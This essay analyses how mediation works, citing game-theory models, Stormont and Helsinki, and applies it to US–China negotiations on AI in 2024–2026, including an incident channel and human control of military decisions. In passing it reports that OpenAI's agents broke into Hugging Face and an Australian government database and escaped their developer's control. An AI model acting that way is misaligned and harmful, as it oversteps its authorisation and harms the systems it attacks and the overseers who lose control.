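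The failure happens largely because the strong side is only just willing to accept 50/50. In the example above, suppose that one weak side in ten claims to be strong. The chance that a strong side offered 50/50 faces a weak rival rises from 31.25% to about 32.2%, and fighting becomes worth 0.503. A strong side gains almost nothing by refusing, but if all strong sides refuse, the talks fail much more often. A cautious mediator could leave a margin by proposing 50/50 to only 15% of unequal pairs, which would lower the chance of a weak rival to about 28%. To keep weak sides honest, it would then have to give up more often, and the talks would fail about 27% of the time instead of 25%. A real mediator couldn't know these probabilities precisely, so it would probably need a larger margin and might lose most of its advantage over direct talks.

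### When the secret is about costs

Confidential mediation loses its advantage altogether if each side knows the odds and hides how much a breakdown would hurt it. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, give an example in which one country makes a single offer to another. War would cost the first country 0.1. It would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. Let *p* be the first country's chance of winning. If it asks for *p* + 0.1, the second country will always agree. If it asks for *p* + 0.5, only a country with high costs will agree, and otherwise there is a war worth *p* − 0.1 to it. The greedier demand brings on average

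½(*p* − 0.1) + ½(*p* + 0.5) = *p* + 0.2,

so the first country takes the gamble, and half the time there is a war.

A second country with high costs would keep 0.4 more of the prize by passing for one with low costs, so it will lie to a mediator whenever what it says could influence the offer. If what it says can't influence the offer, the mediator is useless. Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for any mediator, biased or not, and for any number of private meetings, as long as the parties can always choose to fight and the mediator knows only what they tell it.

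The two results are consistent. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, my rival's secret affects what I would get from a fight, so I become cautious when I don't know it. If the secret is instead my rival's costs, it doesn't affect how I would do in a fight, so keeping me ignorant of it can't make me accept less.

Parties to an AI negotiation would have secrets about their strength, such as how far ahead their laboratories are, and about their costs, such as how much their leaders fear losing control of AI or how badly a slowdown would damage those leaders at home. A mediator could usefully hear the secrets about strength in confidence. But a leader who privately dreaded a race would be foolish to let that fear influence the terms, even through a mediator.

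Fey and Ramsay allow that a mediator with independent knowledge can help. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the American official Robert Gates visited both and shared US intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would benefit from a war. Such mediators are rare, because few know more than the combatants' own spies and are willing to share it. But much of what governments need to know about AI is not a secret held by either side. Nobody in Washington or Beijing knows for certain how likely a given model is to escape control, so a scientific body that tested models itself could tell both governments something new.

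Private meetings can also help parties who don't know their own interests. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between two parties, helping each gradually discover what a settlement would be worth to it. This always makes an efficient settlement possible, whereas a single round of mediation does not. This account seems to plausibly describe ministers who have never had to work out what they would lose from a limit on AI models.

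### Should the mediator be neutral?

A mediator that cares only about peace has a motive to tell each side that the other is determined and can't concede any more, whether or not that is true, because frightened parties are more likely to settle. Both sides can work this out, so neither learns much from what the mediator says. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd argued that some bias solves the problem. If a mediator that would like you to win tells you to lower your demands, you can believe that the other side won't go further. The mediator must not be so biased that it would encourage you to hold out even at the risk of war, and it needs its own source of information about the other side.

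Some successful mediators were plainly not neutral, such as the United States, Israel's ally, at Camp David in 1978. But Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, concluded from both a model and an analysis of past disputes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Which kind is better depends partly on the mediator's job. If the job involves hearing a party's secrets, that party has to trust the mediator not to pass them on, and it would be unwise to confide in its rival's ally. If the job is to deliver an unwelcome message, the recipient's ally may be the best messenger. Two go-betweens, each close to one side, might handle messages better than one neutral mediator, but they would be worse at keeping secrets.

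### What the record shows

Third parties often mediate international disputes. Hörner and colleagues cite a count by Wilkenfeld and colleagues in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those between 1990 and 2001. Single states made up less than a third of the mediators. Casella and colleagues cite other surveys that found mediation in half of all wars between states since the First World War and in almost two-thirds of the crises of 1990–96. The share depends heavily on what researchers count. One older study that Bercovitch and Jackson (2001) describe in *Negotiation or Mediation?* found mediation in 31 of 50 disputes, while another classed only 9 of 131 settlement attempts as mediation, because it counted referrals to international organisations separately.

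It is much harder to say how often mediation produces an agreement that would not have happened otherwise. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that crises with a mediator were more likely to end in agreement. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed 688 disputes between states in which an earlier study had found that mediation worked, separating mediators who only passed on information from the rest. These go-betweens, who had no independent knowledge, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) argues that in civil wars, experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are harder to mislead and more effective.

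Bercovitch and Jackson found that states tend to negotiate directly when a conflict is simple, not very intense and between equals, and to use a mediator when it is long, intense, complex or unequal. This can make mediation look less effective than it is. Suppose that half of 100 crises are easy, with a 60% chance of agreement, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Mediators take 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones, and raise the chance of agreement by ten percentage points in each. On average, they get 19 agreements out of 50 (38%), while the crises without a mediator produce 26 out of 50 (52%). Mediation would look harmful even though it had improved the chance of agreement in every crisis where it was used. The economist Rohner reviewed the research and concluded that a causal effect has been difficult to establish.

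In *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) and an earlier article, Kyle Beardsley found that mediation makes an agreement and a period of calm more likely, but that the peace tends to be more fragile in the long run than one the parties reached themselves. The risk is greatest when the mediator uses threats or rewards. A party may sign because a powerful outsider rewards it for doing so, and then lose its reason to comply when the outsider loses interest. The outsider may also have kept the parties from finding out what each could get from the other.

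An agreement on AI could easily depend on a mediator's continued rewards. If a rich third country gave China access to data centres in return for a concession, the concession might last only as long as the access did. An incident channel is safer because both governments benefit from each warning without outside rewards. The United States and China are closer to being equals than most pairs that use a mediator, and they are not at war, so Bercovitch and Jackson's findings suggest they would mostly deal with each other directly. However, the complexity of the subject makes mediation more likely.

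### Mitchell at Stormont

From June 1996 to April 1998, George Mitchell, a former leader of the US Senate, chaired the talks at Stormont that led to the Good Friday Agreement, alongside a Canadian general and a former Finnish prime minister. As a mediator, he could not impose anything or get all the parties to speak to one another. Some unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay British, objected to him because they thought an American envoy would favour the other side. He stayed, and over many months he won over enough of them by listening patiently.

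Before the talks could start, someone had to decide whether parties linked to armed groups could take part. Britain wanted the IRA to begin giving up its weapons first, and the IRA refused. In January 1996 a commission led by Mitchell reported that the armed groups would not disarm before talks and suggested that they might do so during them. It proposed that every party instead commit to six principles, including using only peaceful and democratic means, disarming fully under independent verification, opposing any use of force to influence the talks, and trying to change the eventual agreement only by peaceful methods. This meant that nobody had to decide whether Sinn Fein was a legitimate party, only whether it had accepted the same conditions as everyone else and was keeping them.

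Sinn Fein could not enter the talks at first because the IRA had ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London. The IRA declared a new ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Fein accepted the principles and joined in September. Within days the IRA said that it had problems with parts of them, so Sinn Fein's acceptance proved little about the IRA. But the conditions had some effect. In January 1998 a small unionist party linked to another armed group left after that group admitted to murders. In February the two governments suspended Sinn Fein for about two weeks after the police blamed the IRA for two killings. Both parties later returned to the talks.

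Two unionist parties, including Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionists, left the talks for good in the summer of 1997, when it became clear that Sinn Fein would join. The largest unionist party, the Ulster Unionists, stayed but would not speak to Sinn Fein's delegates. They addressed their remarks to the chair while Sinn Fein listened in the same room. This was slow and slightly absurd, but it let the Ulster Unionists negotiate with Sinn Fein while denying that they were doing so.

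The talks could hardly have moved if every party had been able to block a decision, so they used a rule of sufficient consensus. A proposal needed the support of both governments, most of the parties, and parties that together had won a majority of the votes in an election in May 1996. Its supporters also had to represent a majority of unionist voters and a majority of nationalist voters, most of whom wanted a united Ireland.

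This rule gave two small parties linked to loyalist armed groups much more influence than their size suggested. Unionist parties had won about 52.4% of the vote, and the Ulster Unionists' 24.2% was just under half of that. The two small parties had won 3.5% and 2.2%, and the support of either was enough to give the Ulster Unionists a unionist majority. Hume's party had won 21.4% and Sinn Fein 15.5%, so Hume's could speak for most nationalists alone. Neither Sinn Fein nor Paisley had a veto under the rule.

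Mitchell set a deadline of 9 April 1998, and the parties agreed the next day. swisspeace notes that most final concessions come just before a deadline, but that a mediator who imposes one can look partial and loses credibility by not keeping to it. Mitchell could take that risk because both prime ministers had come to Belfast to finish the agreement.

The institute also points out a drawback of sufficient consensus. Full consensus lets any party block an agreement, but it may leave fewer people trying to undermine it later. Paisley's party campaigned against the agreement, overtook the Ulster Unionists in 2003, and refused to govern with Sinn Fein until 2007. Voters had approved the agreement by 71% to 29%, so its opponents could delay it but not easily end it. Referendums in other countries would not bind a government that stayed out of an AI standard.

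The rule could still help AI talks with many participants. Negotiators might treat a common test as agreed once the United States, China and a majority of the other states with advanced AI supported it. No small state could then block it alone, and neither great power could be outvoted by the other and its allies. The entry principles would transfer less easily, because Sinn Fein wanted to join the talks badly enough to accept conditions, whereas Washington and Beijing can meet without a mediator.

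### Who could mediate on AI?

Several governments and organisations have offered to host talks on AI, and some have helped with the wording of texts. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have asked any of them to hear its secrets and propose terms.

Among scientists, Singapore has come closest to doing a mediator's work. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped to organise its 2025 AI conference, said that it is one of the few countries on good terms with both East and West. He added that because it won't build the most powerful AI itself, it has an interest in getting the countries that will to talk to each other. Singapore also hosted the 2015 meeting between China's and Taiwan's leaders, who called each other "Mister" to avoid titles that either side rejected. Staff of competing American and Chinese companies contributed to its AI conferences, so experts on both sides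 evidently accept it as a host, but this is only weak evidence that their governments would confide in it.

Switzerland's strength is hosting. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and trade negotiators from the two countries met there a year later. Nothing suggests that the Swiss shaped the AI discussions. Switzerland's neutrality also depends on whether other countries accept it. After Switzerland adopted European sanctions against Russia in 2022, Moscow refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, saying that it was no longer neutral. If Switzerland joined Western restrictions on chips, Beijing would probably respond similarly.

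Britain had a diplomatic success in November 2023, when it invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, over objections from some British politicians. The United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration committed them to very little, which probably made it easier to sign. Britain also has the independent knowledge that Fey and Ramsay consider essential, because its AI Security Institute tests the leading American companies' models. But it has no comparable access to Chinese models and is one of America's closest allies, so China would be unwise to tell it about a hidden weakness. If Kydd is right, though, Britain might be the right country to persuade Washington that a Chinese refusal was genuine, because Washington knows that Britain would prefer America to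 get more.

A mediator closer to Beijing would have to deliver the unwelcome messages there. Pakistan played this role in 1971, when it was friendly with both the American and Chinese governments and passed the notes that led to Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China. No country is an obvious choice for this role on AI, and one without its own experts could relay what the Americans said but not judge whether their technical claims were true.

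The United Nations has the opposite problem from Britain, because China wants it at the centre of AI governance and the United States rejects any UN authority over the subject. The UN could still do a narrower job, since Russia and Ukraine let its officials help run their grain agreement while disagreeing about nearly everything. Its scientific panel could also supply facts to both sides without mediating. But the model requires a mediator to be willing to give up on two strong governments, and the secretary-general would find this particularly hard because member states and the press would see it as a failure of the UN.

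Private mediators are easier for governments to use and to disown. The Shaikh Group's Geneva meetings of 2023 did not require any government to recognise another's right to be there. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, also in Geneva, has brought Chinese and Western experts together on the military uses of AI. Such organisations depend on donors, who may not want to pay for talks that the mediator abandons. Casella and colleagues think that professional mediators can still commit to walking away because they have long-term reputations to protect. That is plausible for a mediator who handles hundreds of commercial disputes, but a mediator of AI talks might have only one case, and both clients would know how much it wanted to keep them.

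## The talks between the United States and China

As far as is publicly known, the United States and China have negotiated about AI without a mediator. Their officials and presidents have discussed AI at a handful of meetings since 2024, several of them within days of a new American restriction on Chinese technology.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The delegations explained their approaches to AI risk but issued no joint text and set no date for a second meeting.

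Afterwards the White House called the exchange candid and constructive, and said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called it constructive, but said China had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a rise from 25% to 50% on semiconductors. Hass probably found the session so poor because the Americans had come to discuss dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese had come to discuss access to it.

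Biden and Xi made more progress on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, where they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments published the commitment in almost the same words, so each could later quote the other's account back to it. The commitment was also easy to understand because it covered a single act. China's willingness to say anything about nuclear weapons was notable because it had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan.

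On 2 December, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List. Biden left office in January, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue for the next 20 months.

### The road to the September agreement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, AI was discussed only lightly there. But on 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts of the summit. She found that both used the phrase "strategic stability", but that Washington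 was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, when He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade talks, met US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade except for one sentence. The meeting was the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump. China's commerce ministry called it their first on AI, but they had already met in Geneva 28 months earlier. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the US side had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

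Security officials and diplomats had led the talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators were now in charge. They have more power to make deals, and could in principle exchange an AI commitment for a trade concession. However, they may also treat AI as just another item to announce, and neither Bessent nor He controls the armed forces or the laboratories whose conduct an agreement would have to change.

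Trump received Xi on 24 September. That morning he posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Hours later, Xi said beside him that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The White House published the results of the talks late on 25 September. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the results included a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

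Once again the two countries issued no joint document. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in its own statement but called it by a different name. On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November, in a speech to an American association that promotes relations with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said that Americans should have no illusions about how much the two countries differ.

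### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI, and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, not a joint agreement, and he had said much the same at the White House in September. The article does not mention military AI, and the only agreement it reports is a promise to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

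Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At his news conference on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the remarks quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump did not connect the regulations or guardrails to weapons.

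According to VOA, no written statement released after the meeting included the military understanding. The public therefore knows about it only from the American side, which has not reliably described Xi's opinions. In September, Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI alone, shortly before Xi said something different. Trump also says Xi likes the term "super intelligence", which Chinese officials do not use.

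Bessent had raised human judgement in his speech nine days before Shenzhen, so the subject was probably on the agenda, and Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima. It seems likely that the two presidents discussed it and that Xi did not object. It is much harder to tell whether Xi thinks he made a promise. He may have agreed to more than Beijing wanted to publish, or he may have repeated his general formula and been generously interpreted.

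### What remains undefined

Even if Xi accepted Bessent's wording, the two governments would still have to agree on what it meant. Bessent gave a broad version and a narrow one in the same interview. The broad version requires humans to take part in every military decision that AI makes. The narrow one says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow some AI decisions that the broad version forbids.

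| Use of AI | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile automatically | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A general launches a swarm of drones that choose their own targets | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An officer glances at a machine's target list for a few seconds and approves it | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI system starts a major attack by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

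Neither navy could accept the broad version as it stands, because missiles can arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The narrow version forbids only what almost no general would want to do. Bessent's other phrase, that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, falls somewhere between the two and might rule out the drone swarm. The two governments have also not said what makes an operation "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance, a gap that TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out. Using an AI agent to disable a power grid might not count as a military operation at all, particularly if an intelligence agency did it.

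"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima commitment, because the officer in the third case is involved but controls very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

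The incident channel has similar gaps. The meaning of "incident" is still unsettled, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone," which was really a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed on that link in June 1963, in a signed memorandum that specified the equipment and the cable route. They used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain what their fleets were doing.

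But the memorandum didn't say when either side had to use the link. A separate agreement in 1971 did, by requiring each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems.

An AI equivalent would need similar categories, and the two best-known incidents of 2026 show how difficult these are to write. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and one got into an Australian government database. Neither target was Chinese, so a channel for incidents that affect the other country's security might not have required the United States to notify China. Yet Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know that the agents were loose on the internet. The governments could require notice whenever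 an agent escapes its developer's control, wherever it goes, but American companies' most embarrassing failures would then be reported to a rival government.

It isn't clear whether the channel is operating yet. Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's report on Shenzhen mentions that it had opened, or that the exchange promised for November had taken place as a separate meeting. The presidents' hour together may have been that exchange.

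### Chips, copying and "dangerous" models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

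The rule broke no promise, since Washington had never agreed to stop tightening its controls. But Xi had made loosening them one of his main requests in September. American officials see the controls themselves as a safety measure because they slow the development of powerful models by a government they distrust, while Beijing sees them as evidence that safety is a pretext. Pakistan's foreign minister had voiced that suspicion at the UN Security Council, warning that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

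The controls may also be becoming less useful in bargaining. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they were building their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He took this as good news, since he thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s wouldn't win much from China. Offering better chips might, but Trump has ruled that out.

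Accusations of copying are another source of friction. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in Washington in September, along with the risks of frontier models, but the AI results that The Korea Times lists don't mention intellectual property. The accusations complicate Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, because a company that believes its rivals trained their models on its model's answers will be reluctant to show them how that model behaves, even for safety purposes. The two governments could start with methods that both have already published, but experts at the unofficial talks have been sharing those for years.

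Bessent made cooperation harder in the interview where he announced it. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that any attack carried out with SI came from them. This was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The claim could also damage the incident channel. If Washington says publicly that all AI attacks are Chinese, Beijing will worry that any warning it sends will be treated as a confession, and an American official who reports an escaped American agent will be contradicting the Treasury secretary.

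Trump added to the confusion in Shenzhen, where he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call, at the same talks, for human control. Trump's statements are consistent if "globalist" refers to rules made by international bodies and he would accept rules that he and Xi make for themselves. This fits what his officials have told the UN. But "anything to control" would also cover joint guardrails, so Chinese negotiators can't know whether he opposes only international regulation or all controls.

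Rivalry has not stopped the talks so far. The Geneva meeting took place despite Biden's tariffs, and the Shenzhen meeting took place despite the chip rule. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had given no other foreign leader. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly observe that competition over chips, models and computing power has not eased, but that both governments still think it useful to talk about AI.

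### Do small promises lead to larger ones?

Supporters of narrow agreements think they get the two governments used to negotiating with each other. Officials get to know their counterparts and learn what the other government means by its words, and keeping a promise on an easy subject makes a promise on a harder one seem less risky. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two sides might want to start with something relatively easy because this "can also build more mutual trust". However, he was talking about farm trade, and gave AI and chip controls as examples of contentious subjects.

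The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter link in 1963, then reached an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. This sequence is some evidence that one agreement can lead to another. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and that fear could have produced all three agreements without any of them causing the next.

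Sceptics reply that the promises change nothing. Neither president wants a machine to start a war without him, so neither gave anything up by saying so. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and renewed in 2023 already called for weapons that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment". China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. About seven weeks before Shenzhen, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and nobody in Washington has suggested that the new understanding will change those plans.

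China's handling of earlier crisis calls also supports the sceptics. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. In a crisis, Beijing has tended to treat answering as a favour it can withhold to show displeasure. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way when both countries needed it.

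The sceptics' argument is weaker when they conclude that a promise changes nothing because it requires no sacrifice. Such a promise can still be useful if military AI is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. An army that thinks its enemy has handed targeting to machines may feel it must do so too, or be too slow. But the promise has to be believable, and a remark in a television interview is unlikely to make it so.

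So far the events fit both interpretations. The Lima commitment produced no habit that survived the change of president, which favours the sceptics, though new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects. In 2026 each summit added something on AI, first a dialogue, then a channel, then the reported understanding on military decisions. This could reflect either a growing habit or two leaders' need for something new to announce every few months.

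Andrew Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, proposed judging the September summit partly by whether China showed measurable progress on its earlier promises. The test is good if it applies to both countries. The most useful evidence would be conduct that sceptics would not expect, and the clearest example would be a warning sent through the channel about an accident that embarrassed the sender.

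Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be building a habit of dealing with the other side or only making announcements. Suppose also that, after a serious accident in its own laboratories, the first kind of government would warn the other side half the time, and the second kind one time in twenty. A single warning would raise the probability that the government is building a habit of dealing from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Another friendly summit should leave that probability almost unchanged, because both kinds of government hold friendly summits. The numbers are invented, but a warning would still be stronger evidence than a summit if the exact values were somewhat different.

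Domestic changes in either country would also be informative. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human responsibility for military AI have not passed. If Trump backed them, or if China's army published rules limiting what its commanders could delegate, that side would be accepting a constraint it could not quietly drop. Continuing the AI talks after a serious quarrel would be informative too, since Beijing has suspended other talks with Washington over Taiwan. The AI talks survived the November chip rule, but this is only mild evidence because China also had a trade truce to protect.

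Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, a few weeks before the truce ends on 10 January 2027. The reported preparations for the meeting are about trade. A joint Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the presidents may have to settle the tariff cuts it is working on and the future of the truce. Bessent says he is approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

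Miami would still be an easy place to test Bessent's account of Shenzhen. If Xi did agree that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation, the two governments could each publish that sentence, as they did with the nuclear commitment in Lima. This would require no inspectors and no concession on chips. If Beijing still published nothing, Xi most likely either had not made the promise or did not want to be held to it.

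## Who should be at the table

Trump and Xi could publish a one-sentence statement about military AI on their own, but it would bind only their armed forces. Russia, Israel and other makers of autonomous weapons would have had no part in writing it. Small groups usually agree more easily, but more countries may regard the rules as their own if a larger group writes them.

### The arithmetic of agreement

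Each added party brings more relationships to manage and another government that can refuse. If a text needs everyone's acceptance, and each of *n* parties accepts independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95ⁿ.

| Parties | Pairwise relations | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% |
| 35 | 595 | 17% |
| 128 | 8,128 | 0.14% |
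| 193 | 18,528 | 0.005% |

If each party independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text, ten parties will all accept it about 60% of the time, and 193 will do so about once in 20,000 attempts. To give 193 parties the same chance as ten, the drafters would need a text that each party accepts with probability 99.7%. Few texts are that attractive unless they require almost nothing, so drafters of universal agreements tend to remove whatever might lose a signature.

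The calculation exaggerates the difficulty because governments do not decide independently. If the 193 governments belonged to six groups that always moved together, and each group accepted with probability 0.95, all 193 would accept 74% of the time. The UN General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, and in August 2025 it created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance this way.

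Governments agreed on a resolution for the UN's AI panel partly by keeping it vague. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel. The resolution did not even say how the panel's rules of procedure would be written.

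### How 35 states agreed in Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe shows that hostile blocs can agree on a substantive text by consensus. Thirty-five states took part: the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe, including both Germanies. The rules gave each state an equal voice and required consensus for every decision. Foreign ministers opened the conference in Helsinki in July 1973, diplomats spent almost two years drafting in Geneva, and the leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975.

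The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders in place since the Second World War. Western governments wanted commitments on human rights, family visits and the movement of information. Delegates from either bloc could rarely propose a compromise themselves, because the other bloc would treat it as a concession and ask for more. Diplomats from neutral countries such as Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland therefore coordinated small informal drafting groups, where they could try out wording that neither bloc had proposed.

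In the summer of 1974 the talks were stuck on a Soviet demand that the promises on human contacts be subject to each country's own laws, which would have made the promises nearly worthless. The neutrals put together a compromise that both blocs accepted. It placed every state's right to determine its laws in the general principles at the start of the document, balanced by a sentence requiring states to respect their obligations under international law. Unlike the mediators at Stormont, the neutrals were also full participants, with interests and vetoes of their own.

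Consensus also gave the smallest participants a great deal of power. In July 1975, with the date of the summit almost settled, Malta refused to agree until the text mentioned reducing armed forces in the Mediterranean. The other 34 delegations were furious, but they gave in.

If 35 states each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, they would all accept it only 17% of the time. The Helsinki states were closer to three groups (NATO and its friends, the Soviet bloc, and the neutral and non-aligned), which would all agree 86% of the time if each had the same 95% chance. The groups were not fully unified, since Romania often defied Moscow and Malta defied all three groups, but they did most of the bargaining. It also helped that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, badly wanted a summit to sign the result, so Western delegations had less need to hurry.

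The Final Act was not legally binding, and its military promises were modest, such as 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Soviet citizens who set up groups to monitor its human rights promises soon went to prison, although the promises gave them and foreign governments something to cite. AI talks would need a similar group of countries that both powers tolerate and that can draft an agreement. Singapore and Switzerland are candidates, but no group of neutral states has yet worked together on AI as the neutrals did in Geneva.

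### Where governments now discuss AI

Governments currently discuss AI in several places with different members and rules.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Latest result | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers invited by the host | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declaration, New Delhi, February 2026 | Varies; the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris |
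| Conferences on military AI (REAIM) | 85 governments in 2026 | Each government chooses whether to sign | Declaration signed by 35 | The United States and China did not sign |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Consensus | Agreement to work on possible rules until 2028 | None of the largest military powers |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts acting for themselves | The experts agree on their own reports | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Governments, deliberately |
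| UN Global Dialogue | Delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations | No negotiated text | Summary by the two co-chairs | About 30 UN members |
| Security Council briefing | 15 members and invited speakers | No vote at a briefing | No decision | Most UN members |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary cooperation | Joint tests of models | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | "Extensive consultation" | Founding agreement, July 2026 | The United States and its main allies |

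The AI summits gained signatories as their focus moved away from safety. In 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. In Seoul six months later, the EU and 27 countries signed a ministerial statement, but China did not. About 60 governments signed in Paris in February 2025, among them China and India. The United States refused after Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain refused because it thought the text was too weak on national security. Any change to the text that satisfied the United States would probably have put off Britain, and vice versa.

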